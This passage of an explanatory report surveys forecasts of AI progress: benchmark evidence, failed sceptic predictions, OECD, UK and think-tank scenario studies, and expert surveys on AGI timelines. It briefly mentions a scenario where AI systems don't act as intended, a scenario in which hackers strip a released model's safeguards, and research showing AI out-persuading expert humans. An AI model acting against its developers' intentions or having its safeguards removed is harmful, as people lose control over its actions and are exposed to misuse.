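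Freelance projects come with a clear brief and end when the client accepts the result. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they warn that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole digital job.

Software provides evidence from outside the tests. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

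If both figures describe the same tools, programmers produced 2.8 times as much activity but only 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much activity. Amdahl's law gives a possible reason. If coding originally took about 36% of the time, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise total output by 30%. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and fix what goes wrong.

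This is good evidence that measures of activity exaggerate AI's usefulness. It's weaker evidence of muddling, because AI may take over reviewing and testing too. Releases might also have become larger, and companies need time to change how they work. Flat downloads could mean people didn't want more software.

### Doubts that didn't last

Many specific predictions by people who doubt that AI will reach AGI have failed. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun said that even a much larger language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Everyone knows this, but he thought no text explained it. By the following year, ordinary chatbots could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object.

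Later doubts concerned harder tasks. Some people took the very low early scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the ARC-AGI-3 games as evidence that language models needed a new idea, but by September 2026 Astra had done well on both. The United Nations University's article about the freelance test emphasised a 97.5% failure rate, but within nine months the best model's success rate had risen more than sixfold.

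Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are unusually easy to check, and the second already looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so the prediction may still hold on a strict reading.

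These reversals don't prove that every gap will close. People remember the doubts that proved wrong more easily than the ones that held up, and nobody has kept a full list of both. Models still don't learn a job over several months as an employee does, and that may be harder than any of the earlier gaps. But doubters have moved from questions a child could answer to puzzles, and then to professional projects that take days. Their examples would not have had to become so much more demanding in four years if each missing ability were as important as the last.

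## How scenario studies and forecasters weigh the paths

Governments and research groups have tried to deal with the uncertainty about AI's path in two ways. Scenario studies describe several futures, mostly without giving odds, while surveys and forecasting panels give odds and dates, usually without specifying a path.

### Four futures for 2030

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. They come from a working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, so they aren't the OECD's official view. For the paper, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence available up to October 2025, extrapolated past trends and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics.

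They assign no probabilities. The closest they come is reporting that the nine specialists expected performance in line with the slowing and continuing scenarios. All nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, and some doubted that AI would match people even over decades.

The paper scores nine AI abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In the stalling scenario, the scores stay at their late 2024 levels.

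| Ability | Late 2024, and if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (checking its own reasoning) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
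| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but need detailed instructions and checking. If it slows, they can handle clearly defined jobs of hours or days and run errands on the web, but still struggle to learn new skills on the job. If it continues, they can complete many month-long digital projects while people set the direction. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work and can revise their own strategies, though robots still lag.

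Hobbs and colleagues treat AGI as a further variation on the accelerating scenario because they define it as requiring a 5 on all nine abilities, including the two physical ones. Under any definition limited to cognitive work, the accelerating scenario already includes AGI.

The same few drivers determine which scenario occurs. They include the returns to larger models, how well reasoning training works outside mathematics and programming, the supply of new algorithms, and limits on chips, data, energy and money. Policy could also slow or stall progress. Another driver is how much AI itself speeds up software development, and controlled trials have produced conflicting results. In one set of trials, developers with coding assistants finished 26% more tasks in the same time. In another trial, experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI but believed it had sped them up.

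### Four rules for doubling

Hobbs and colleagues made the scenarios concrete by starting from the time horizons of 2025 and applying a different rule to each scenario. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stops. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer. If it continues, the doubling time stays the same, at about seven months for software. If it accelerates, each doubling comes 10% faster than the last. The table gives some of the resulting horizons for mid-2030, at a 50% success rate.

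| Task | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Difficult mathematics | 3 hours | 17 days | Over a month | Over a month |
| Navigating websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over a month |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| Driving without human help | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

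A "day" here seems to mean 24 hours of human work. GPT-5's horizon on METR's old tasks was 138 minutes. Eight doublings over 56 months would bring it to about 590 hours, which is 24.5 days of 24 hours, or more than 14 working weeks.

The accelerating rule is a hockey stick in the strict sense. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in 2031. The table doesn't show this because it stops in 2030 and doesn't cover horizons above a month.

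All four software figures start from the same number, so the differences between them come entirely from the assumed rule. The figures are useful for imagining each future, but they aren't evidence about which one is coming.

### Scenarios with more than one variable

British officials considered a wider set of uncertainties in 2023. They consulted more than 70 experts and chose five factors, such as capability and safety, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. They ruled out the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

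The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates this work and makes job losses a sixth factor. Its five scenarios follow three trajectories:

| AI in 2030 | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Progress has slowed, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | *Slow Burn*, with limited adoption; *Open Frontier*, with wide adoption and harms that are hard to contain |
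| Progress has continued, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | *Augmented Growth*, where people stay involved in most work; *Transformation Economy*, where AI pushes them out of it |
| Progress has taken off, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | *Take-Off*, with rapid growth, widespread job losses and systems that don't act as intended |

The middle row meets the Google DeepMind report's definition of AGI, which requires AI to do at least as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. By that standard, three of the five scenarios reach AGI by 2030. Only *Take-Off* comes close to the Forecasting Research Institute's standard.

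The British study gives no likelihoods either. It assumes no intervention by the British government, because officials use the scenarios to test possible interventions. Unlike the OECD paper, it has no trajectory on which progress stops. One of its key findings is that capabilities will keep increasing. It projects some gains even in a sharp slowdown, as companies find new ways to build AI into products.

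*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes five scenarios with two endings each. Its two main variables are whether automated research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and whether a single actor dominates.

In its *Plateau* scenario, whether progress resumes depends on one training run. By late 2026, a shortage of good data and a lack of investment have stopped companies from training ever-larger models. The leading company then bets on a training run five times the size of any public model's. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and people concentrate on using the tools they have. In the other, the run succeeds and progress resumes. A rival soon matches the new model and releases it openly, and hackers remove its safeguards.

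### What the scenarios leave out

The six paths fit these studies unevenly.

| Path | Hobbs and colleagues | Government Office for Science | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *Continues* | *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* | Partly, in scenarios of gradual progress |
| S-curve | *Stalls* or *Slows*, if one method runs out | *Slow Burn*, *Open Frontier* | *Plateau*, in which existing methods level off |
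| Hockey-stick | *Accelerates* | *Take-Off* | Scenarios with fast automated research |
| Moonshot | No scenario; breakthroughs help cause *Accelerates* | No scenario | Partly, in the second ending of *Plateau* |
| Erratic | No scenario; investment and policy are drivers | No scenario, though one future can turn into another | Partly, through the trade war and funding slump in *Plateau* |
| Perpetual muddling | *Stalls* or *Slows*, but only to 2030 | *Slow Burn*, *Open Frontier*, but only to 2030 | First ending of *Plateau*, but only to 2029 |

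None of them can really represent perpetual muddling, because they end too soon. Slow progress until 2030 is compatible with AGI in 2040, and Hobbs and colleagues report that some of their experts expect roughly that. The erratic path is missing because planners want a few distinct futures to test a policy against, and one that keeps changing speed is awkward to use.

Leaving out the moonshot path is harder to justify, because many researchers think AGI needs a new idea. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers that the website Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 52% said this would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough and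 26% thought they might be.

Some of the respondents who thought AGI needs a breakthrough still didn't expect a long wait. In the same poll, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% in three to five. Those groups make up 66% of the sample, so at least 18% must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will arrive within five years. The sample is small and probably far from representative, but a scenario should cover views like these.

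### A share of the panel is not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel does give numbers, such as its median date of 2050 for AGI if it arrives this century.

An earlier question to the same panel was closer to the six paths. The experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would later choose each one as the best fit. On average, they expected 23% to choose "rapid".

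The institute first reported this as if the experts had given rapid progress a 23% chance. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, objected in a comment that the institute hadn't asked anyone for a probability. The institute then reworded its report.

Very different beliefs can produce the same average. Suppose every expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". The average is 23%, although nobody expects most of the panel to judge progress rapid. The average is also 23% if every expert sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, but in that case it is the probability that the panel will judge progress rapid. The published figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it can't be read as the odds of a hockey stick.

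The experts also disagree more than the averages show. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports their estimates of the chance that, by 2040, AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famously hard mathematics problems. One quarter of the experts gave 81%, and another quarter gave 30%.

### 2042 or 2098

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, which also studied discontinuities. The survey has run four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents answered in December 2024, before most of today's leading models came out.

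AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

Survey respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents also answer a separate question about when every occupation will be fully automatable. The table gives the years by which respondents, taken together, put the chance at 50%.

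| Survey taken | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The latest dates for the two questions are 56 years apart, even though the answers should be almost the same. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the dates differ so much. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as surgeon or priest, and of everything that could go wrong. The change of wording moves the date by far more than the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters.

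The trend is more informative than either date, because AI Impacts asked the same questions each time. In eight years, the expected date for AI to perform every task moved 19 years earlier, so the wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If AGI were always 20 years away, the date would have moved later instead. Differences between the samples may explain some of the change, but the date for every occupation has also moved earlier since 2022.

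If anything, the sample probably makes the dates too late, because it includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws on. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers may know more about unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

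### Why the dates differ

Much of the disagreement arises because people are forecasting different things. In July 2026 the Metaculus medians for the weak and strict versions of general AI were about four years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, and it allows AI to cost up to five times as much as people. AI Impacts' definition covers physical work too and requires machines to be cheaper than people. AI Impacts' respondents still gave an earlier date than the panel, so definitions can't explain all of the disagreement.

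These forecasts also depend on conditions. The panel's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on AI Impacts' 2023 round, assumes that science continues undisrupted, which excludes wars and most deliberate slowdowns. A forecaster who agrees with the respondents about the technology but expects governments to hold AI back should therefore give a later date. The respondents were divided about slowing down. In 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic with faster progress over the next five years, 34% with slower progress and 29% with the current pace.

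The strength of the feedback loop matters most for forecasts that start from a trend. Moss's analysis of METR's results compares a straight-line trend with one that bends upwards. The upward-bending trend reaches automated coding, as defined by the AI Futures Project (the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*), about two and a half years earlier. Both trends fit past results about equally well, so the gap comes from whether a forecaster expects progress to speed up.

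Assumptions about inputs have the opposite effect. The computing slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled delays a one-month horizon by four years. Survey respondents presumably make similar assumptions, but they rarely have to state them. This makes a survey's median date hard to update after news about chip orders or automated research, because nobody knows how much the respondents had already allowed for.

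### How the forecasts have held up

AI progress on software tasks has already outpaced the OECD scenarios. The stalling scenario set a limit of 4 hours, which models passed before the paper was published. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes on METR's old tasks in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the new ones in the month the paper came out.

The faster scenarios have been little more accurate on software. For October 2026, the *Continues* rule gives a horizon of about seven and a half hours and the *Accelerates* rule about eight. Both rise to about 12 hours if they start from GPT-5's higher score on METR's newer tasks. By the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra could reportedly complete tasks that take a working week, or about 40 hours, which is close to the 48 hours in the *Slows* scenario for mid-2030.

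This doesn't show that AI is on the accelerating path, because a constant doubling time of under four months would have had the same effect. The paper's mistake may have been its starting speed. Progress could also still stall, at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues had in mind. Their experts expected programming to be among the areas with the fastest gains, so the software result is weak evidence about robots or social skills.

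*Plateau*'s dates have been wrong in the same direction, though CFG didn't offer it as a prediction. In the story, progress has largely levelled off and investment has dried up by late 2026. In reality, the Epoch Capabilities Index was ahead of its trend that November, and the largest cloud companies were spending nearly $700 billion over the year. AI shares did fall sharply, but spending hadn't fallen with them.

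Some forecasts have been too optimistic. Metaculus users have pushed back their date for weakly general AI. In 2023, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027. That now looks too high, since in July 2026 the best AI agent matched paid professionals on only about a sixth of freelance projects. However, events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so one miss would hardly count against the researchers.

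The same researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. OpenAI's agents already launch some training runs without help, so AI will probably be able to fine-tune a model by itself earlier than forecast. Forecasters may have been too cautious about well-defined technical tasks and too hopeful about AI doing everything people do, though this pattern rests on only a few cases.
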